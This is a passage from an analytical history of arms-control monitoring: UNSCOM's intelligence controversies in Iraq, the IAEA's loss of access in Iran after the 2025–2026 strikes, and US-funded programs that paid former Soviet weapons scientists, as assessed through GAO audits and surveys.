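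In March 1998 the United States took over the collection, using automatic equipment. It gave UNSCOM's leaders what it considered relevant to weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilize the Iraqi government. American officials confirmed this but said that what they kept had proved of little value. UNSCOM could not check whether it was getting everything relevant. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials called the extra intelligence a byproduct and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam.

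Gellman (1999) reported the second operation in the Washington Post that March, relying on unnamed government employees and documents. In 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its remote cameras to Baghdad through a chain of radio relay stations. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These were ordinary military communications of no use to the inspectors, and nobody told Ekeus or his successor, Richard Butler.

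Washington would neither confirm nor deny this account. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians had often taken the stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, Ekeus, Butler and Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation. Sources in Annan's office also charged that intelligence gained through UNSCOM helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The administration's confirmation did not cover this charge.

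If Gellman's sources were right, the officials involved had considered the damage that discovery would do to arms control, but judged discovery unlikely and the intelligence worth the risk. One official said they did not want to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating as it had. So the agencies had a stake in access to Iraqi communications but very little stake in the survival of the inspections.

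Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept blocking inspectors' visits, mostly to presidential palaces and the security service that protected Saddam Hussein. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the latest request would endanger the regime. At the time, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and senior American officials mostly took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons.

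Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted any inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is hard to test, because the United States might have had other reasons to remove Saddam. The newspaper reports can't have ended the inspections, since Iraq had already stopped them and UNSCOM's staff had left before the December strikes. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return.

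### Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in violation of its obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in, striking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a justification for its attack, according to TRT World's *IAEA*. The timing doesn't show that the vote caused the attack, let alone that inspectors passed information to either attacker.

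Iran then restricted access. In the following months the agency carried out about a dozen inspections, but none at the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, and nuclear facilities came under further attack. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. That month the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

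On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he also said the agency probably wanted to inspect them to assess how well American weapons had worked. He offered no proof of this in the reported remarks. But whatever the inspectors' motives, they would have to establish what survived and where it was to account for Iran's uranium, and an attacker planning another strike would want the same information.

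The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. If enriched further, that could be enough for up to ten weapons. Three days after Gharibabadi spoke, the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said it had lost continuous knowledge of the stock about 18 months earlier and could not confirm that Iran's program was peaceful, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that an inability to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Iran maintains it is meeting its obligations.

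Grossi had told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. With no inspectors there, it presumably relied on satellite pictures. Satellites can show whether anyone is rebuilding a known enrichment plant, but not where a few hundred kilograms of uranium have gone, and they can't always locate a new plant. Iran declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the attack prevented the inspection due the next day, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

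Iran's experience also complicates Coe and Vaynman's theory. In 2019, they explained that the 2015 nuclear deal opened centrifuge plants to inspectors, but not military bases, because the plants would reveal few other secrets. But Israel and the United States later bombed the plants. Keeping inspectors away from other secrets gives little protection when the site they monitor is itself the target.

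### When the monitor might also be the attacker

A host judges inspectors partly by what their employer could do with the information. In the invented example, suppose an agency known for sabotage takes over the visits to declared sites. It visits the same places with the same 65 percent chance of catching a cheat, but it also knows how to use what it sees, so an attack is worth 55 points instead of 40. The deal that was workable no longer is, even if the agency behaves perfectly. The more an agency is known for sabotage or for choosing targets, the less a host can accept it as a monitor.

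The Cold War is a partial exception. Vaynman notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence officers, and that both governments quietly accepted this. Each could inspect the other, and each had enough nuclear weapons to make an attack very dangerous whatever the inspectors learned. Iraq and Iran had no such weapons to deter an attack, and they were to be inspected by bodies that their enemies supported, with no inspectors of their own to send in return.

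### Sending the information through an intermediary

A government that knows of a treaty violation may hesitate to say so, because publishing the evidence could expose its source and deprive it of later intelligence. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international organization can help if it can keep secrets. The government gives it the evidence privately. The organization's analysts compare this evidence with declarations and other sources, its inspectors request access under their own authority, and the public report can rest on what they find. Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it improved its protection of such material.

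An intermediary can also restrain misuse if it receives information from intelligence agencies but sends none back. A UN panel drew this lesson from UNSCOM in March 1999. The Acronym Institute quotes the panel as saying that the relationship with intelligence providers "should be one-way only." In its report to the UN Security Council, the panel also asked for a clear UN identity, independent funding, more analysis by the inspectorate's own staff, and UN employees in place of experts on loan from governments wherever possible. The Council later replaced UNSCOM with a new commission along these lines. Under such rules, a foreign agency can suggest where to look, but its officers don't join the inspections or receive the raw results.

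Coe and Vaynman accept that a trusted third party would in principle remove the trade-off, but they doubt that states will often trust one. The monitoring state may fear that the organization will hide evidence of cheating, while the monitored state may fear that spies will penetrate it. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge another problem, which is that governments gain quiet influence over the organization's work by supplying it with intelligence. A one-way rule also cannot cover an inspectorate's conclusions, because inspections have no purpose unless member governments receive them. Iran's complaint about the board vote concerned such a conclusion.

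The rule also gives the agencies that supply the intelligence less reason to support the agreement. The Pentagon defended New START partly for the information it provided. An agency that hands over its evidence and gets back only a general finding has much less to lose if the agreement ends. The restriction makes the agency's involvement tolerable to the monitored state, but it also removes most of the information the agency would gain. A government that wanted the agency's support would have to offer it something else, such as a mission or money.

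## How Nunn-Lugar programs paid Soviet weapons scientists, and what the payments changed

The United States and its partners paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, hoping to keep them from selling their knowledge to governments such as Iran's or North Korea's. Checking whether this worked was harder than counting missile silos under SALT, because satellites could not show what a physicist worked on outside his grant-funded hours.

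### The fear of 1991 and 1992

Soviet weapons institutes had depended on the central government for money, and they lost much of it. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), many institutes were getting 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets, and salaries often went unpaid for months. A mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month. Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory in a closed city, claimed that its state funding had fallen to about a quarter of its pre-1991 level. Wages and heating took most of what remained. At one physics institute in St. Petersburg, research and equipment fell from at least 40 percent of spending in 1991 to 7 percent or less in 1995.

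Western governments feared that some of these people would look for foreign buyers, and a few did. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the memoir of Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, who wrote that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. Schweitzer (2000) recalls in *Swords into Market Shares* that in 1993 a Hong Kong company advertised "detailed files of hundreds" of Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear experts willing to work abroad.

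Nobody knew how many scientists mattered, but officials in Washington at first estimated about 500: 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 from the chemical and biological programs. Schweitzer, who worked on redirecting biological scientists, thought this was far too low. He argued that most countries of concern already had people to lead a weapons program but lacked engineers and technicians who had built real weapons. He estimated that 60,000 people had such experience. Money that could have paid 500 people well for years would be spread thinly across that many.

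The exodus that newspapers predicted in 1992 did not happen, although senior scientists' pay had fallen below $50 a month. Schweitzer estimated that more than 95 percent of the researchers looking for new professions stayed in Russia, many of them as traders. He thought secrets were more likely to leak during short, officially approved trips abroad. The main Western programs did not begin paying scientists until 1994, so they cannot explain why scientists stayed during the first two years. Loyalty, family and the expectation that the crisis would soon pass were probably more important.

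### Four programs, only partly Nunn-Lugar

Germany proposed an international fund for weapons scientists in 1991. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community signed an agreement in November 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Members of the Russian parliament objected that diplomatic status would let the center's staff spy without fear of punishment, and that its audits would give foreigners access to highly sensitive sites. The offer of money had raised the transparency-security trade-off again. The parliament had not finished debating the agreement when President Yeltsin dissolved the body in October 1993. The four parties then agreed to start the center provisionally, and it opened in March 1994.

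The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, based in Kyiv, worked in much the same way. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to create it in 1993, and it began funding research in 1995.

The US Energy Department had two programs of its own. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, linked former Soviet institutes with American national laboratories and, in most of its later projects, with an American company that shared the cost. It was supposed to produce lasting private jobs as well as short-term pay. The Nuclear Cities Initiative followed in 1998. It aimed to create civilian work in the closed cities that built Russia's nuclear weapons and to help Russia shrink its weapons complex faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted ten of these cities. The initiative ended in September 2006, after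 its agreement with Russia expired.

Only the science centers began with money from the Defense Department, which ran the Nunn-Lugar program, though people often call all of these programs Nunn-Lugar work. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that Congress provided the American contribution to the centers through the Defense Department for fiscal years 1994 and 1995 and through the State Department afterward. The two Energy Department programs developed alongside the Nunn-Lugar effort.

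| Program | First funding or start | What it offered | Money, from GAO's 2001 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC, Moscow | 1994 | Research grants paid to individuals | $283.2 million for projects by March 2001, all donors |
| Science and Technology Center, Kyiv | 1995 | Research grants paid to individuals | $45.3 million for projects by March 2001, all donors |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | 1994 | Paid research with commercial aims | About $110 million committed by December 2000 |
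| Nuclear Cities Initiative | 1998 | Civilian jobs, with no direct pay to scientists | About $16 million committed by December 2000 |

The United States supplied a little under half of the two centers' project money, and the European Union just under a third. By the end of 2000, American grants had supported 590 projects at 431 institutes, which had employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists at some point. Projects from all donors had employed about 21,000. The centers' officials estimated that the Soviet Union had between 30,000 and 75,000 such scientists when it collapsed, so the centers could have reached anywhere from 28 to 70 percent of them.

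### One grant from proposal to result

In about 2000, a team at a Russian nuclear institute that wanted to study reactor safety would write a proposal and send it through the institute to the Russian government, which had to approve it before the team could apply. The government also certified which team members were senior weapons scientists, and the State Department could not check this independently.

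This power could keep the State Department away from people it badly wanted to reach. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Defense Ministry never submitted a proposal, so the department had no access to their senior scientists.

The Moscow center made sure each proposal had a work plan and forwarded it to the donors, who each chose their own projects. The United States reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year from both centers. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute also working with Iranians in a sensitive field. Science advisers asked two or three American specialists whether the research was worth doing. The officials recommended against a project if senior weapons scientists made up less than half of the team.

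They also asked whether the research could help someone build a weapon. They rejected, for example, a rocket that would have launched several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. (The same resemblance was why the NRO had failed to write a testing rule for SALT.) Biological research was harder to judge. Schweitzer visited a former weapons laboratory near Moscow where engineers, now working on public health, had built nozzles that exposed mice and rats to a fine spray of bacteria. Producing such a spray was also a major difficulty in making a biological weapon.

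Many suitable proposals got no American money. Before the March 2001 meeting of the Moscow center's governing board, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, judged 92 suitable and paid for 31. Once the board approved a project, the center's staff and the scientists worked out a detailed agreement. The State Department sometimes insisted on an American collaborator or more travel to the West. Work began when the center's executive director signed the agreement.

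The center then paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, after checking a financial report each quarter. The institute received no more than 10 percent of the project's cost for overhead such as electricity and heat. Senior weapons scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, while the average Russian worker earned about $4.

The budget below uses the real daily rate for senior scientists and the real limit on overhead. The other numbers are invented, but the total is close to $211,000, the average U.S. payment per project for 35 projects that GAO examined.

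| Item in a two-year project | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 senior weapons scientists | 20 × $21 × 100 days × 2 years | $84,000 |
| 12 junior scientists and technicians | 12 × $10 × 100 days × 2 years | $24,000 |
| Computers, chemicals and glassware | | $48,000 |
| Travel to conferences | | $24,000 |
| Institute overhead | 10 percent of the total | $20,000 |
| Total | | $200,000 |

Each senior scientist received $2,100 a year for 100 days of work, more than twice what an average Russian earned for 220 days. Foreign weapons programs could offer far more. According to Schweitzer, two American journalists reported in 1998 that Iranians were offering Russian biologists $5,000 a month. At $21 a day, a scientist who worked the center's maximum of 220 days would earn $4,620 in a year, less than one month's pay under the Iranian offer. The grants could make staying in Russia tolerable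 for scientists who preferred not to leave, but they could not match Iran's offer to those who were willing to go.

### What the auditors could check

Specialists and accountants from the center spent a day at the institute at least once during a project. They interviewed scientists in private, compared timesheets with financial reports and looked at results. U.S. Defense Department auditors also visited a sample of projects. They carried out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, about half of them with a technical expert who could tell whether the research matched the hours claimed.

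Most of the problems were small. In Ukraine, the worst case officials recalled was a scientist who had charged for time he spent in the hospital, and he paid the money back. Some scientists reported their planned hours instead of the hours they had worked, though the technical experts thought many had worked longer. At one Russian institute, scientists on two projects could not show enough work for the time they had charged, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute fixed the problem. The auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, which left time to tidy the records.

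In 2000 nearly half of the 6,544 senior scientists on American projects worked on them for 50 days or fewer, and only 207 worked 200 days or more. The auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did with the rest of their year. The agreements did not forbid the scientists to continue other research for their institutes, including research on Russian nuclear weapons. The State Department told GAO that tracking people when they were not working for the centers would be impractical, but it was confident in the centers' monitors, many of whom had been weapons scientists.

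When the project ended, the team submitted a final technical report and the payments stopped. The scientists could apply for another grant or try to sell what they had developed, and by 2001 the centers were helping some of them with business training and patents. Schweitzer wrote that many projects were not renewed. Most were too focused on basic research to interest companies, and the Russian government could not afford to take them over.

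### Asking scientists whether they would leave

The programs were meant to stop scientists from selling their knowledge, but nobody could directly observe whether a scientist would have sold it without them. In *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, Deborah Ball, an analyst at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, tried to measure scientists' willingness to sell instead. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. The State Department's science center program paid for the survey.

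About 20 percent of the scientists surveyed said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. That included 12 percent of those who had received Western grants and 25 percent of those who had not. With roughly 300 people in each group, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while past weapons work made no difference.

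Ball and Gerber concluded that the programs worked. They repeated this in the published version, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), but warned that a fifth of the scientists remained a concern.

Their conclusion goes beyond what this kind of comparison can prove, because the donors did not award grants at random. Scientists with good Western contacts may have been both more likely to receive grants and less likely to consider working for one of these states. For example, if 10 percent of scientists with such contacts and 30 percent of those without them would consider it, and 90 percent of grant holders but only 25 percent of the others had these contacts, the survey would find exactly 12 percent among grant holders and 25 percent among the others even if the grants had no effect. The unsuccessful applicants would make a fairer comparison because they had also wanted Western money,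 but there were only about 70 of them, and the 25 percent figure combines them with people who never applied.

*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* reports that Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to leave, which counts partly against this objection. If the difference arose only because grant holders were more talented or better at raising money, holders of Russian grants should also have been less willing to leave. But Western contacts could still explain it, since they would help far more in getting a Western grant than a Russian one.

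Saying that one would consider a job is also weak evidence that one would take it. Some scientists may have hidden their willingness from interviewers, and others may have exaggerated it to keep receiving grants. The survey asked about moving abroad, while Schweitzer worried more about short trips.

The survey also missed many of the people who worried Western governments most, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes. Tikhonov (2001) had reached some of them earlier in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment that surveyed workers in five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent earned less than $50 a month, and 58 percent of the experts had to take second jobs. Fourteen percent wanted to work outside Russia, though many may have had Europe or America in mind, and 6 percent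 were interested in moving "any place at all." At the missile enterprises, 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex, and one respondent reasoned that he would be "working, not robbing or killing."

Tikhonov's results confirm that the danger was real several years after the grants began, but they don't show whether the grants reduced it. The American government had no regular way to find out. The White House's *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* rated the State Department's program "moderately effective" in 2004. The improvement plan that followed called for a review of how to monitor the program's effect on scientists' attitudes.

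### A stronger test, on different scientists

The best evidence that small grants could change what Soviet scientists did comes from a private program. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time, to more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. Applicants needed at least three publications in listed journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compares scientists who just met this requirement with those who just missed it.

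People so close to the line were probably much alike in talent, contacts and ambition, so the money probably caused any later difference between them. They also had little chance to adjust to the rule, because it counted past work and the foundation paid out within four months of announcing the program. This design avoids most of the problem with comparing grant holders with everyone else.

The grant more than doubled the number of papers published by scientists near the cutoff. It also kept people in science, especially outside Moscow, where they had fewer other ways to earn a living. It reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow. The final version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), reports that the effects lasted.

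However, another of Soros's grants, which gave $1,000 to the research teams of the strongest applicants, seems to have made emigration easier, probably because the leading scientists stayed productive enough to attract foreign employers. A program meant to keep experts at home could have the same side effect if it improved their reputations abroad.

Ganguli studied basic researchers, mostly outside the weapons institutes. She measured whether they published and where they lived, so her results cannot show that a grant kept anyone from helping Iran. They do make Ball and Gerber's conclusion more believable, because modest payments changed scientists' decisions when the alternatives were very poor. The $500 grants cost about $13 million in all and required almost no monitoring. Much of the science centers' elaborate procedure therefore served to direct money to weapons scientists and prove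 that they had done the work, and it may have added little to the effect of the money.

### Who received the Energy Department's money

Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had trouble directing its money to weapons scientists. In 2007 the Energy Department said it had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payment records for 97 projects, which had paid 6,453 people. Of these, 3,472 (54 percent) had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The department's guidance required at least 60 percent of each team to have Soviet-era weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

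The auditors chose projects with complete records, not a random sample, so the 54 percent figure may not hold for the whole program. The records also depended on what scientists said about themselves. Energy Department and laboratory officials defended one biological project by saying that its scientists had instructions not to discuss their weapons work, but GAO found that people on the same project had been free to declare it.

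Other cases are harder to defend. One team grew from 27 people in the proposal to 152 on the payroll, and the auditors found no evidence that the department had reviewed the added people. A laboratory official was sure that another project supported former biological weapons scientists, but the project's Russian leader told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons. The department canceled the project that month.

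GAO also found that 972 of the 6,453 people were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes it contacted said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff. Bellona (2008), an environmental organization, quoted Congressman John Dingell's concern that the program had "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists.

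The case for excluding young scientists was weaker than Dingell made it sound. Officials at Livermore told GAO that older experts pass on their knowledge, so a young colleague could become a risk too. Ball and Gerber's survey offers some support for this view, since older scientists were less willing to work for the states named in the survey. A second paper from that survey, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that younger scientists were also more likely to hold individualistic views of their responsibilities. But accepting this argument would leave the program with no natural end, because a working institute always has another generation to support.

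### Counting lasting jobs

The Energy Department also said its program had helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs. It relied on good-faith reports from American companies and foreign institutes and did not check their numbers. One company official estimated the number of jobs by dividing his firm's spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in the firm's Moscow office. An institute credited with 350 jobs told the auditors that it employed no more than 160 people in the new business, most of them part time.

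The largest discrepancy was in a project on thorium fuel for nuclear reactors, which the department credited with 510 jobs. More than 400 of these depended on a separate Energy Department contract, and by the time of the audit no more than 12 people still worked on anything related to the project. Of all 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time, so the scientists who held them could still be working at a weapons institute for the rest of the week.

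GAO did not produce its own total, so the number of lasting jobs is unknown, though it was probably well below 2,790. Some projects led to real businesses. The National Research Council had found earlier that a researcher at a Moscow electronics institute had more orders for his laser measuring instruments than he could accept and was setting up a German subsidiary, but the council thought his success might be exceptional.

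The Energy Department accepted 8 of GAO's 11 recommendations but rejected the most important one, a full reassessment of whether the program was still needed, saying it had already done one. GAO answered that the department's internal reviews, from 2004 and 2006, covered its scientist programs as a whole and predated the end of the Nuclear Cities Initiative. Department officials also argued that Russia's recovery was uneven and that foreign governments could still recruit particular experts.

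The State Department had meanwhile begun to "graduate" institutes that could pay salaries regularly and attract other funding, but the Energy Department was still supporting 35 projects at 17 of these graduated institutes. The departments used different standards to decide when the danger had passed, and only the State Department's standard allowed the payments to end.

### What the payments changed

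The evidence that the programs changed careers is weak. The governments that founded the ISTC recognized from the start that one or two years of support would not permanently change a weapons scientist's career. Schweitzer estimated in 2000 that about a third of the 60,000 core specialists still worked on weapons, a third had retired or gone into business, and a third were in their laboratories seeking civilian uses for their skills, largely with foreign grants. Those who had gone into business had left weapons work most completely, mostly without the programs' help.

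There is a better case that the grants helped scientists through the economic crisis. Officials on both sides had expected the crisis to last only a few years, after which Russian industry and the Russian government would employ the scientists, but the recovery took longer. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 institutes told GAO that they were paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern. Many said the American program had been especially useful in the late 1990s, when conditions were worst. They had an interest in praising their donors, but by then several also said they no longer needed the money. Russia's economic growth solved the problem, and the grants probably made it less dangerous in the meantime, though nobody has shown how many scientists would otherwise have sold their knowledge.

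Some of this money also supported institutes that continued to do weapons work. At Arzamas-16, about 50 ISTC projects paid 1,200 scientists for roughly half their time. GAO had warned in 1995 that scientists paid this way might spend the rest of their time on weapons. The National Research Council found no evidence that ISTC money directly paid for military research, but it learned that an institute's director could cut a grant recipient's regular pay and give the difference to colleagues. A grant for reactor safety could therefore indirectly help pay a weapons designer, even if every timesheet was accurate.

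ISTC officials answered that their aim was to keep knowledge from reaching other countries, not to stop weapons research inside Russia. A designer who stayed at Arzamas-16 was not taking that knowledge to Tehran. This defense is fair, and it explains how the programs could do some good without shrinking the institutes' weapons work. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that arms control advocates were still praising the ISTC for supplementing salaries at underfunded weapons institutes, which is close to what its critics had accused it of doing.

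The conditions on the money fit this narrower aim. American reviewers could refuse an institute that worked with Iran in sensitive fields, and Congress later barred the Energy Department's program from paying any scientist or institute found to have discussed weapons business with a country of concern. Congress also excluded people still working on chemical or biological weapons or on missiles to deliver them, but GAO's description of the law lists no such ban for people still designing nuclear weapons. A nuclear scientist could therefore lose his grant for dealing with Iran but not for still designing Russian warheads. As Russian pay recovered, the grant became a smaller share of a scientist's income, which reduced even this limited stake.

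## Which agencies gained from threat reduction, and which ended it

The money meant for Soviet weapons scientists also gave work to the organizations that handled it. In the United States, the departments of Defense, Energy and State each gained a new task and a budget, and the Energy Department's laboratories kept much of the money they were supposed to pass on. In Russia, the atomic energy ministry and its institutes received help, while the security service had to let foreigners into cities that Soviet maps had left out.

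### What the American departments did with the programs

Weiner (2011), in *Our Own Worst Enemy?*, studied four American programs: the two science centers, counted as one; the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention; its Nuclear Cities Initiative; and a Defense Department effort to convert weapons factories to civilian work. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, an excerpt from the book, puts their cost up to 2008 at more than $1.2 billion. Weiner concludes that the programs failed to move significant parts of the Soviet weapons complex into civilian work. She credits them, however, with supporting some scientists who had little or no other income, and with bringing the two governments closer than American leaders would otherwise have chosen.

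She attributes the failure to two problems on the American side. Congress never settled whether the money was defense spending or charity to a former enemy, so program managers always had to worry about the next restriction. The larger problem, in her view, was that each department did the job in whatever way suited it. She argues that the United States would have fallen short even if Russia had cooperated fully and Congress had provided generous funding.

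The Defense Department handled the conversion of weapons facilities to civilian work like ordinary procurement. *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, an Arms Control Association article that Weiner adapted from her book, describes how the department gave contracts to the lowest bidder, who might never have converted a factory or worked in Russia. Washington had promised high-technology projects, but many of the winning companies made simple consumer goods. One scientist said it was like asking the nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos to make baby diapers. Most of the institutes that volunteered made conventional weapons, and the department accepted them instead of looking for institutes that worked on nuclear or biological weapons. Congress began to doubt that the work improved American security, and funding shrank.

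Some of these contracts worked. Turpen (2007) describes a New York company that used $3 million from the Defense Department to convert a factory in Kazakhstan that had made nuclear-tipped torpedoes. The factory began producing tanks that the region's oil and gas industry needed for very cold liquids, and most of the workers kept their jobs.

The State Department wanted good relations with the other governments that paid for the science centers, so it designed a selection process that all the donors could accept. It gave less attention to finding the scientists most likely to sell their knowledge or the projects most likely to become businesses. When the centers needed more money to create jobs in the late 1990s, the department made it easier for other American agencies to commission research through them. Those agencies supplied more than 90 percent of the money for the Moscow center's new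 scheme, but most of them wanted short research contracts.

The Energy Department's laboratories wanted research money and a say in how to spend it. In 1999, government auditors found that less than 40 percent of the money for Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention projects reached institutes in the former Soviet Union. Most of it went to the American laboratories, which quarreled over it. The seven smaller ones complained that the "three gorillas", Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, steered the program toward big projects that would create few jobs. The big three replied that the "seven dwarfs" knew little about weapons and had joined to increase their budgets. The laboratories also ignored requests from headquarters for better records, so the program could not prove what it had achieved.

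The laboratories were more hostile to the Nuclear Cities Initiative. Its headquarters chose the projects, and the early ones were community development and low-technology jobs for anyone in the closed cities, so the laboratories had little to do. They often called the work misguided or counterproductive, and the program struggled to find political and financial support. It also had a small budget and trouble with Russian security officials, so the laboratories' hostility does not fully explain its failure. The two programs had much the same purpose, but the laboratories were far more willing to support the one that employed them.

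It is hard to say how much all this damaged nonproliferation. In *Looking out, looking in* (2009), Weiner herself wrote that there were almost no documented cases of former Soviet experts selling their knowledge. Fedchenko (2012), in *Book Review*, mentions one possible case, that of Vyacheslav Danilenko. In 2011 the IAEA discussed his involvement in Iran's nuclear program. If few scientists were ever likely to sell their knowledge, a program that created few jobs wasted money but may have done little harm to security.

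Fedchenko, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called Weiner's book thorough and found its conclusions convincing. Christopher Ford, reviewing it in 2013, called it an important contribution "as an account of bureaucratic political travails". Weiner's ranking of the causes is more open to doubt than her description. She shows that departmental habits damaged the programs, but none of the programs ever had full Russian cooperation, so nobody can check her claim that such cooperation would not have been enough. Turpen also complained of turf battles between American agencies, but put some of the blame on Russia and the other host governments.

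### Weapons laboratories and loose uranium

The same American laboratories did much better, for a few years, at helping Russia secure its nuclear material. This work, which officials called material protection, control and accounting, included fences, alarms and guards to stop thieves, and measurements and records to show if uranium or plutonium went missing. Talmadge's 2005 study *Striking a Balance*, based partly on interviews with participants, compares two ways the countries tried to do this work.

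One approach to securing nuclear material was negotiation between governments. About $10 million of the first $400 million in Nunn-Lugar money was for this purpose. The State, Defense and Energy Departments had to agree on every American position, which limited the talks to about one significant exchange every few months. Russian officials distrusted American motives and did not want to admit that they had trouble controlling nuclear material. In September 1993, after more than a year of talks, the two sides agreed to improve security on one production line at Elektrostal, a civilian fuel plant. The line handled low-enriched uranium, which posed almost no danger. The agreement left out the plant's thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs.

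The other way was for the laboratories to deal with each other directly. American and Soviet weapons scientists already knew one another from joint verification experiments in the late 1980s. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and their two Russian counterparts exchanged visits in early 1992. At first, the Energy Department allowed the laboratories to cooperate only on basic science and gave them no money for it, so the American directors used their discretionary research funds, according to the notes to Talmadge's article.

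In April 1994 a new undersecretary of energy, Charles Curtis, told Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, to try working with Russian scientists on nuclear security as well. The Russian scientists got approval from Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, in a weekend of telephone calls. Within six weeks Hecker was at Arzamas-16 signing contracts. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the scientists chose a building where a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman protected highly enriched uranium. They had largely finished a model security system there by the end of the year. The first round of work cost less than $2 million.

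These projects won support because they gave officials something to look at. Experts from all over the Russian nuclear complex came to see the Kurchatov system in February 1995. Mikhailov later moved the exhibit to his own office and showed it to hundreds of officials. Rose Gottemoeller, who worked on Russia at the White House, recalled that Washington had given up knocking on the ministry's door, and "suddenly Minatom was knocking on our door". (Minatom was the atomic energy ministry.)

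The scientists also chose when to involve their governments. Hecker said that each side persuaded its own officials. By the time ministries saw a plan, the people who would carry it out had already agreed on the details, and officials found it awkward to refuse. The Russian scientists brought the FSB, Russia's security service, into the early informal talks, which made it less likely to veto the work later.

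The laboratories even found a way around part of the transparency-security trade-off. Russian law kept Americans out of the most sensitive buildings, but Washington wanted proof that the Russians were using American equipment properly. The scientists agreed on "assurances", which consisted of signed statements by Russian officials, technical reports, and photographs and videotape of the equipment in use. These allowed the security work already under way at the two Russian weapons design institutes to extend to their most sensitive buildings without Americans entering them.

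American spending rose from about $40 million in 1995 to nearly $115 million in 1997, and the Energy Department's interest grew with it. The Defense Department supplied about three quarters of the money in 1995 and a seventh in 1996, and after that the Energy Department paid for everything. By the end of 1996 the laboratories were working at nine Russian sites, five of which Talmadge rated as highly significant because of the nuclear material they held. The governments' own program had started at 17 more sites in the mid-1990s, but most of those held little of it.

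### Too much control from headquarters

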